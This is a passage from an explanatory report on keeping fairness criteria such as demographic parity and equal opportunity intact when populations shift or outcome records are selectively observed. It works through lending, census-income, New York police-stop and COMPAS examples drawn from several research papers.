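Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) measured the loss in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. They trained logistic regression models on data from 80,000 Californians, again to predict incomes above $50,000. They chose settings using data from three other states, then tested the models in eleven more, where 68% to 95% of residents were white. The two groups were white people and everyone else.

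One method they tested was a post-processing correction set to allow a gap of one percentage point. In the eleven states, the gap in positive rates averaged 4.0 points with the correction and 12.2 without it, while the gap in true positive rates averaged 5.7 points with it and 8.1 without it. Accuracy stayed at about 75%. The correction therefore kept about two thirds of its benefit for demographic parity but less than a third for equal opportunity. The equal opportunity benefit is also uncertain, because the gaps in true positive rates typically varied by about two points between repeated runs.

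This correction doesn't use a person's race in its decisions, so the result doesn't directly measure how well group-specific thresholds work in other states. For every ten-point rise in the white share of a state's population, the corrected model marked about two percentage points fewer people as high earners, while the uncorrected model's rate changed by 0.4 points. A likely reason is that a correction that doesn't use race has to favor features that are more common among non-white Californians, and fewer people in whiter states have those features. Lipton and colleagues' group-blind model similarly favored long hair.

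Building fairness into training doesn't avoid the problem. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Che and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model trained to be fair on Californian census data became unfair in other states. In Taturyan and colleagues' test, a model trained under a demographic parity constraint had an average gap of 7.9 points, almost twice that of the post-processed model.

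### Three kinds of change

Thresholds that produce parity in one population may or may not produce it in another, depending on how the two populations differ. The table shows what happens within one group when the institution keeps its thresholds and only one thing changes.

| What changes | Positive rate | True and false positive rates | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate | Moves | Stay the same | Lost |
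| The mix of people | Moves | Move | Kept if scores are true probabilities |
| The link between features and outcome | Stays the same | Move | Lost |

In the first case, which researchers call label shift, more or fewer people have the outcome, but those who have it look the same as before, and so do those who don't. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, and half of each group would repay. It accepts 50% of each group, so its decisions satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. If group B's base rate then falls to 30%, the lender accepts

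0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

of B. Demographic parity is now off by 12 points, while equalized odds still holds exactly. The share of B's accepted applicants who repay falls from 80% to 63%.

In the second case, called covariate shift, the mix of applicants in a group changes, but people with the same features are as likely to repay as before. Suppose half of a group's applicants score 0.9 and half score 0.6, and the threshold is 0.7. Of 100 applicants, 75 should repay, and the lender accepts 45 of those 75, a true positive rate of 60%. Then the mix changes to 20 applicants who score 0.9 and 80 who score 0.6. Now 66 should repay, but the lender accepts only 18 of them, or 27%. If the other group hasn't changed, a gap of 33 points has opened between the groups, even though every score is still correct.

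The lender can repair this without waiting to see who repays. Adding up the new applicants' scores gives the expected number of repayers, both overall and above any threshold. To return to a true positive rate of 60%, the lender needs to accept about 40 of the 66 expected repayers, which it can do by accepting everyone who scores 0.9 and a random 36 of the 80 people who score 0.6. The false positive rate is then 48%, up from 20% before the shift, because the score now separates this group's repayers from its defaulters less well.

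This method needs scores that equal the true probabilities, and calibration on average isn't enough. In an earlier example, 30 applicants shared a calibrated score of 0.7, but half of them had a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 50% chance. If only five of the next 30 applicants with that score have a 90% chance and the rest have a 50% chance, about 57% will repay. The score is then no longer calibrated, even though the relationship between files and repayment hasn't changed. Fixed thresholds can fail when the mix of people changes even if the model is accurate, but an accurate model lets the lender recalculate them from scores alone.

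In the third case, the relationship between features and repayment changes. Suppose the original applicants are still split evenly between scores of 0.9 and 0.6, but a rise in interest rates means that only 60% of those who score 0.9 now repay. The scores are the same, so the lender still accepts 50% of the group, but its true positive rate falls from 60% to 50% and its false positive rate rises from 20% to 50%. The lender can discover this only from new outcomes. If the mix of applicants changes at the same time, demographic parity can fail too.

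### Which kind of change the census data show

Ding and colleagues left open why parity was more stable over time than between states, but Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests an answer. They used a statistical test to score each variable by how far it seems to have shifted. Between states, race scored highest by far, at 0.26, followed by sex, working hours and type of employer at about 0.03. Income, the outcome, scored 0.0001. Over time within a state, income scored 0.1 and every feature scored below 0.01.

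The differences between states looked mostly like differences in the mix of people, which can change both positive rates and error rates. The changes over time looked more like a shift in base rates, which doesn't affect error rates. That shift could still have broken demographic parity, but only if base rates had changed by different amounts in different groups. The share of high earners probably rose in every group, because wages were rising while the cut-off stayed at $50,000.

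Neither description is exact. Pay for the same job differs between states, so the link between a person's features and their income must change to some extent. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes such changes as common in tabular data, because the tables omit variables that affect the outcome. This is a problem for institutions that want to reuse thresholds in a new place, since most credit, college and hospital records are tables.

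### Updating thresholds when base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied label shift in which each group's base rate can change by a different amount. They prove that equal opportunity and equalized odds carry over exactly to the new population. Demographic parity carries over only if

(change in A's base rate) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (change in B's base rate) × (TPR_B − FPR_B),

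where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Apart from a coincidence of this kind, demographic parity survives a change in base rates only if the decisions are no better than random. Predictive parity, meaning equal repayment rates among accepted applicants, is also fragile. Their formula implies that it survives only if the odds of repaying change by the same factor in both groups.

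They also propose a way to restore demographic parity before any new outcomes arrive. It first estimates each group's new base rate. In the label-shift example, the lender observes that it now accepts 38% of B, and knows that it accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. The new base rate must then be

(38 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 30%.

Next, the method corrects the scores. If the base rate moves from π to π′, a score p becomes

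p′ = rp / (rp + q(1 − p)), with r = π′/π and q = (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

When B's base rate falls from 50% to 30%, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.5. Finally, the method finds thresholds that give every group the same positive rate among the new people. It tries many shared rates and keeps the one with the fewest estimated errors.

Asiaee and Aryan tested this on artificial data with two groups whose base rates swapped, from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The last column is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

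| Thresholds | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.7% | 10.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Refitted on new people, scores unchanged | 81.0% | 2.3 points | 14.9 points |
| Refitted after correcting scores | 81.0% | 2.0 points | 15.2 points |

Correcting the scores added almost nothing. An institution can restore demographic parity by choosing new thresholds that accept the same share of new applicants from each group. The correction is more useful for estimating how many mistakes each set of thresholds will produce.

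The original thresholds can't have satisfied demographic parity before the shift, because the groups had nearly equal error rates and different base rates. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen to a lender that had fitted its thresholds for demographic parity. By Asiaee and Aryan's formula, one group's positive rate would have risen while the other's fell, leaving that lender with a gap of roughly 25 points, which is larger than the gap for a lender that had done nothing.

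The researchers also tested the method on the 1994 census data, with women and men as the groups. When they set the base rates at 15% in one group and 40% in the other, the method reduced the gap in positive rates from 18.9 percentage points to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. They produced the shift by resampling people within each combination of sex and income, which ensured that their assumption held exactly, as it rarely does in real shifts.

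The wrong assumption can produce absurd estimates. In the earlier example, applicants scored either 0.9 or 0.6. Suppose the lender sees the share scoring 0.9 fall from 50% to 20%. If the mix of people has changed, 66% of the new applicants should repay. But if the lender assumes that only the base rate has changed, it will estimate a base rate of zero. In the old data, 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters scored 0.9, so a population in which 20% score 0.9 would have to consist entirely of defaulters. The lender can't tell from the new scores which assumption is right, because the scores are the same in both cases.

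Refitting the thresholds also requires data on enough people. In the artificial data, the gap fell below five points once the researchers had data on about 500 new people in each group.

### Bounds and guarantees

An institution may want to know how far parity could slip before it uses its thresholds somewhere new. Chen and colleagues derived upper limits for this. If only base rates change and there are two groups, the gap in positive rates can grow by at most

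(change in A's base rate) × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + (change in B's base rate) × |TPR_B − FPR_B|,

with each change counted as positive. In the example where B's base rate fell by 20 points, the limit is 20% × 60% = 12 points, which is exactly what happened. The limit is too pessimistic when both groups' positive rates move in the same direction.

The formula also shows that the same change in base rates causes a larger demographic parity gap when the classifier is more accurate. If the lender had accepted 95% of repayers and 5% of defaulters, the same fall in B's base rate would have opened a gap of 18 points. A lender that chose at random would have had no gap. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee that parity will transfer.

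Their limit for a change in the mix of people depends on how much more or less common each kind of person becomes. For each group, let β be the original positive rate and V the variance, in the original population, of the ratio between each kind of person's new and old shares. The gap in positive rates can grow by at most the sum, over both groups, of

√(β(1 − β) × V).

In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the first kind of applicant became 0.4 times as common and the second became 1.6 times as common. V is therefore 0.36 and β is 0.5, so the limit is 30 points, which equals the actual fall in the positive rate from 50% to 20%. The limit is largest for groups with a positive rate near 50%.

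Chen and colleagues compared these limits with changes in the census data. The limit for base rates was higher than the actual change between 2014 and 2018, but of the same order of magnitude. When they moved models between states, the limit for the mix of people was informative only for some thresholds. If both kinds of change happen together, an institution can't simply add the two limits.

A more practical problem is that the institution has to know how large the shift will be. Once it has enough new applicants to measure V, it can calculate their positive rates directly and no longer needs a limit. The formulas are most useful before then, for working out how large a change the thresholds could tolerate.

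Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, built a guarantee into training instead. Their Shifty algorithms are designed to produce a model that, with high probability, stays within a chosen fairness limit after the population's demographic makeup changes. The user supplies the new makeup or a range of possible ones. If Shifty can't establish the guarantee, it returns no model.

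The guarantee assumes that people within each demographic category stay the same and only the categories' shares change. When the categories are the protected groups themselves, a change in their shares leaves each group's positive rate and error rates unchanged, which preserves parity. Parity can fail when the shares of some other characteristic, such as age, change. Suppose a lender accepts 60% of young women, 40% of young men, 40% of older women and 60% of older men. If half the applicants of each sex are young, it accepts 50% of women and 50% of men. If 80% are young, it accepts 56% of women and 44% of men.

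Giguere and colleagues reported that Shifty provides its guarantee without loss of performance, given enough training data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments with the original code. They found support for the guarantee but could not confirm that it came without a loss of accuracy.

Taturyan and colleagues found a large loss when they included Shifty in their test of Californian models. Their own method mixes models trained with different weights on the two groups. The table shows averages for the eleven other states, with gaps in percentage points.

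| Method | Demographic parity: accuracy | Gap | Equal opportunity: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 75.1% | 12.2 | 75.1% | 8.1 |
| Post-processing | 75.3% | 4.0 | 75.4% | 5.7 |
| Training under a constraint | 76.0% | 7.9 | 76.3% | 3.6 |
| Mixture of reweighted models | 76.4% | 5.2 | 76.5% | 2.2 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 64.0% | 0.3 |

Shifty came closest to parity by a wide margin, but a model can stay near parity in any state by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. Shifty's accuracy was close to the 63% that predicting a low income for everyone achieves nationally. In at least one state, its true positive rate was about 60 points away from the uncorrected model's average in California, so it almost certainly missed most high earners in that state.

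The mixture did better than post-processing on equal opportunity and slightly worse on demographic parity. It required training about 50 models in this test, so it can't help an institution with a fixed model. Its theoretical guarantee covers the overall rate of positive decisions, not parity. If a model gives a positive decision to 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%. Taturyan and colleagues guarantee that the mixture's rate will stay near a target as the groups' shares change, which would be valuable to a college with a fixed number of advisers. Like Shifty's, the guarantee assumes that each group is internally the same as before, and Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't quite true of the eleven states.

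### Monitoring after deployment

Since no guarantee covers every kind of change, an institution has to keep checking its thresholds after it starts using them. It can measure positive rates immediately, because they depend only on its own decisions. Asiaee and Aryan also suggest forecasting them. If a lender learns that unemployment has risen sharply in one group, it can estimate the new base rate and use their formula to predict the gap in positive rates.

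Sampling error determines how quickly an institution can detect a problem. With 500 decisions per group each month and positive rates near 50%, the measured gap has a standard error of about three percentage points. A 12-point gap, as in the label-shift example, would be obvious within a month, but the institution would need to combine about five months of decisions to distinguish a three-point gap from zero. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

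Positive rates are weak evidence about equal opportunity or equalized odds. In the label-shift example, B's positive rate fell by 12 points while its error rates stayed the same, so a lender that cared only about equalized odds would have been wrong to react. In the interest-rate example, the positive rate didn't change while both error rates got worse. To check error rates, the institution needs outcomes, which may take a month for hospital readmissions and two years for loan defaults.

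Once outcomes arrive, the lender can also use them to identify what kind of change has occurred. If repayers and defaulters each have the same distribution of scores as before, only the base rate has changed. If people with the same score still repay at the same rate, a change in the mix of people is the more likely explanation, and the lender can recalculate its thresholds from the scores. Suppose 200 of B's applicants scored 0.6. If the score is still calibrated, about 120 should repay, with a standard error of seven. If only 100 do, the score has probably lost its calibration in that group, and the lender should recalibrate it before refitting the thresholds.

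The thresholds themselves may cause the shift. Chen and colleagues point out that loan applicants may respond to a lender's rule by changing their features or by not applying again. For example, paying down a credit card may make someone just below the cut-off more likely to repay, or it may only raise their score. An institution that has just changed its thresholds should therefore check them against new outcomes sooner than usual, although a lender learns outcomes only for the people it accepts.

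## Police stops: thresholds fitted on a selected population

Police learn whether someone is carrying a weapon only if they stop and search that person, just as a lender learns who repays only from the people it accepts. An institution that fits thresholds on such records can equalize error rates among the people recorded and still treat groups unequally in the population it judges. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) worked out when this happens and estimated its effect in New York.

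### How past decisions distort thresholds

Suppose a lender has 300 applicants from each of groups A and B. Both groups have the same distribution of scores, and each score equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. The lender's records come from earlier applicants with the same distribution of scores. Loan officers approved all the earlier applicants in group A, but in group B they approved everyone who scored 0.8 and only a random half of the rest.

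| Score | Applicants per group | Repayers per group | Repayers in A's records | Repayers in B's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 200 | 160 |

With a threshold of 0.55 for everyone, the lender accepts 150 of the 200 repayers in each group, so equal opportunity already holds. But in the records the true positive rate is 75% for A (150/200) and 84% for B (135/160), because many of B's low-scoring repayers never got a loan. The lender concludes that its rule favors B and raises B's threshold to 0.7. B's rate in the records falls to 75% (120/160), which appears to close the gap. Among all applicants, however, B's true positive rate is now 60% (120/200) compared with 75% for A, so the correction has created a 15-point gap against the group that the loan officers treated more harshly.

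Kallus and Zhou show that the gap left after an equal-opportunity correction is always

(A's true rate − A's rate in the records) − (B's true rate − B's rate in the records),

with each group at its own threshold. The two rates in the records are equal by design, so they cancel out. In the example, the gap is 0 − (60% − 75%) = 15 points.

Any gap will run against B when A's repayers in the records have lower scores than A's repayers in general, while B's have higher ones. Kallus and Zhou describe this as giving A more benefit of the doubt. More often, a lender prefers high scores in both groups, so the recorded repayers in both have higher scores than repayers in general. The gap still runs against B if this distortion is larger for B at the thresholds the lender uses.

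Thresholds that equalize true positive rates in the loan records can leave them unequal among all applicants, even if the loan officers weren't prejudiced. Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 applicants, using a formula that makes each one's chance of past approval equal to their chance of repaying. The disadvantaged group had fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Whenever thresholds gave both groups the same true positive rate in the records, anywhere from 58% to 95%, the disadvantaged group had a lower rate than the other group among all applicants.

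The gap can also favor the other group. In a test on credit card records, Kallus and Zhou removed the 10% of cardholders with the lowest incomes and fitted a range of thresholds on the rest. These thresholds disadvantaged people below the median age of about 32. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the thresholds disadvantaged the older group.

There is no gap if selection within each group does not depend on anything that affects the score. If the loan officers had approved half of B's applicants at every score, B's records would contain 60, 15 and 25 repayers at the three scores, and would give the correct true positive rate of 75% at a threshold of 0.55.

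### The New York stops

Under New York's Stop, Question and Frisk program, police could stop people on reasonable suspicion of a crime. They stopped about 600,000 people in 2011, and around 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime.

Kallus and Zhou used data on police stops of people suspected of illegally carrying a weapon. They trained a logistic regression to predict that a search would find nothing, based on facts such as the precinct, the person's sex and the officer's reasons for suspicion. They asked what would happen if police used this model to decide whom to search. A positive decision means the person is not searched, so equal opportunity requires police to search the same share of innocent people in every racial group.

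Nobody knows which of the people police didn't stop were carrying weapons, so Kallus and Zhou estimated the citywide rates by giving more weight to stops from precincts where a racial group made up a larger share of residents than of stops. The table compares the rates in the stop records with these estimates.

| Group | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalized odds | Weapon carriers missed, equalized odds |
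|---|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% | 12% |

Under equal opportunity, innocent white Hispanic people were almost twice as likely to be targets as innocent white people. Equalized odds narrowed the range across groups from nine percentage points to seven, but innocent white people were still the least likely to be targets. White people carrying weapons were also the most likely to escape detection.

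The citywide figures depend on Kallus and Zhou's assumption that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble everyone else, even in the officers' reasons for suspicion. This is unlikely, because officers stop people they find suspicious. Giving a whole racial group more weight can't change the error rate within that group, so the differences come almost entirely from where the stops took place. The figures show how the thresholds would perform if police made the same kinds of stops but spread them across precincts in line with where each group lives. They are weak evidence of how many innocent New Yorkers the model would target.

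### Biased records that still give the right thresholds

Under some kinds of bias, a fairness constraint makes decisions more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied records in which some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases are missing or mislabeled as negative. They proved that, under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on these records is also the most accurate for the unbiased population.

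Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants with good files, of whom 70 would repay, and 100 with poor files, of whom 30 would repay. The most accurate rule accepts applicants with good files. But a clerk has recorded half of B's repayers as defaulters, regardless of their files, so B's records show 35 repayers with good files and 15 with poor ones. A model trained on these records gives B's applicants a score of 0.35 if their files are good and 0.15 if they are poor, so a common threshold of 0.5 refuses everyone in B.

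Accepting the good files still gives B a recorded true positive rate of 70% (35/50), the same as A's (70/100), because the clerk mislabeled the same share of repayers in both kinds of file. This rule therefore satisfies equal opportunity. To refuse everyone in B and still satisfy equal opportunity, the lender would have to refuse everyone in A too, which would raise recorded errors from 140 to 150. The best correction is a threshold of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, which accepts the good files in both groups.

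Blum and Stangl wrote about training a classifier under a constraint. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved the result using group-specific thresholds. They showed that these biases change the disadvantaged group's scores but not their order, so a separate threshold can correct for them.

Other criteria are less reliable. Equalized odds can recover the right classifier when positive cases are missing, but not when they are mislabeled. In the example, accepting the good files gives B a recorded false positive rate of 43%, compared with 30% for A, which violates equalized odds. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, which is right when positive cases are missing, because their absence changes the group's mix of files. But mislabeling does not change acceptance rates, and in the example demographic parity leads to the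 same thresholds as equal opportunity.

The proof assumes that both groups have the same base rate, that the best classifier is equally accurate for both, and that its mistakes are spread evenly. If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the constraint works no matter how severe the bias is. Outside those limits it can fail. For example, if the clerk had mislabeled 60% of B's repayers, refusing everyone in both groups would have produced the fewest recorded errors. Sharma and Deshpande found that recovery can also fail when the same bias affects the records repeatedly. They caution that such simple models can't accurately represent real bias.

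These results are compatible with Kallus and Zhou's because the clerk's errors did not depend on applicants' files, whereas the loan officers mostly turned away people with low scores who would have repaid. Loan officers and police normally act on what they can see of a person, so missing outcomes will probably cause the problem that Kallus and Zhou describe. Blum and Stangl's result is more relevant to a prejudiced labeler who marks down strong and weak candidates alike.

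### How much data recovery takes

Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on finite samples. They created artificial populations with a 20% minority and removed varying shares of the minority's positive cases from the training data. They fitted equalized-odds thresholds with Fairlearn and compared the resulting decisions with those of the best classifier for the unbiased population.

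With 30,000 training examples, the corrected model made the same decisions as the best classifier in most cases, but 300 or 3,000 examples were not enough. With the smallest samples, the tool sometimes couldn't run because the base model gave everyone in a group the same prediction.

Training under an equalized-odds constraint gave similar results. With 300 examples, the model agreed with the best classifier on 84% of people, rising to 94% with 3,000 examples and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples and no more than a fifth of the minority's positive cases missing, an uncorrected model came closer to the best classifier than the constrained model did. Outcomes in these tests were so noisy that even the best classifier was right only 60% of the time, and a lender with more predictable outcomes might need less data. But the model had only seven parameters, and more complex models usually need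 more data.

Recovering the best classifier also required equal base rates. When the base rate was 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, the model trained under the constraint agreed with the best classifier on only 42% of minority members. Thresholds generally did even worse for the minority. When base rates differ, parity itself moves decisions away from the most accurate rule, as in the original loan example.

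An institution can't check this condition from biased records. In the clerk example, B's records show 50 repayers among 200 applicants. If B's true base rate were 25%, an honest clerk would have produced the same records, and lowering B's threshold to 0.25 would mean accepting 100 people, 65 of whom would default.

### Outcomes that the decision changes

Outcomes can also be misleading when the institution's decision changed them, as when a student finishes college only because an adviser helped. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* proposes counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal error rates for the outcome that would have occurred without the intervention.

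The paper simulates a school district where tutors have been reaching 60% of the minority students who would otherwise fail, and 40% of the majority students who would. If tutoring prevents half of the students it reaches from failing, then of every 100 minority students who need a tutor, 70 fail and 30 pass. A model that flags 80% of recorded failures and 10% of recorded passes in both groups satisfies ordinary equalized odds. But it flags 59 of every 100 minority students who need a tutor, compared with 66 of every 100 such majority students. If the district followed the model, it would tutor 59% of the minority students who need it, down from 60%.

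The correction randomly flips some of the model's decisions, using estimates of what would have happened without the intervention. These estimates come from similar people who didn't receive it. They are valid only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if everyone had some chance of going without the intervention.

The researchers tried this on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants, counting more than three days in jail as the intervention. The gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants fell from 24 percentage points to 5, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 18 points to 3. The method flipped 9% of the labels, and the estimated error rate rose from 36% to 39%. The data contained only a few facts about each defendant, so the researchers present this as an illustration, not a finding about COMPAS.

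### What an institution could collect

A lender can start by keeping the files of the people it refuses, with their scores, groups and the decisions it made, and then compare approval rates at each score. In the first example, it would find that loan officers approved all of B's applicants who scored 0.8 but only half of those who scored lower. Counting each lower-scoring person in B's records twice would restore the correct figures of 120, 30 and 50 repayers. Kallus and Zhou recommend this kind of weighting, but it fails if the loan officers relied on something that predicts repayment but isn't in the file, such as an impression from an interview.

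Two simpler approaches can hide the gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that a lender that measures the true positive rate only among people its current rule accepts will always get 100% in every group. The paper also shows that filling in the missing outcomes with predictions introduces an error that depends on each group's rejection rate and on how wrong the predictions are. With B's threshold at 0.7, the lender refuses 80 people in B who would repay. If its model predicts that only 40 of them would, B's true positive rate appears to be 75%, the same as A's, but is actually 60%.

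The lender would get the most informative evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. This costs money and some of those borrowers will default, but it shows how people at every score repay. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy can be estimated exactly if selection depends only on recorded facts and everyone has some chance of being selected. Without such assumptions, the records give only a range of possible trade-offs, but that range is sometimes enough to prove that another rule would be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in positive rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

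Random approvals don't reveal mislabeling, so an institution also needs a second measure of the outcome, such as a fresh review of some files by people who can't see which group each person belongs to. A school that wants to know who needs a tutor has to record who got one and why, and it needs outcomes for similar students who didn't have one.

Police have fewer options because they can't search people at random under a rule that requires reasonable suspicion, and their records contain nothing about the people they chose not to stop. Census figures can show which neighborhoods and groups are overrepresented in the stops, but not how many of the people police didn't stop were carrying weapons.
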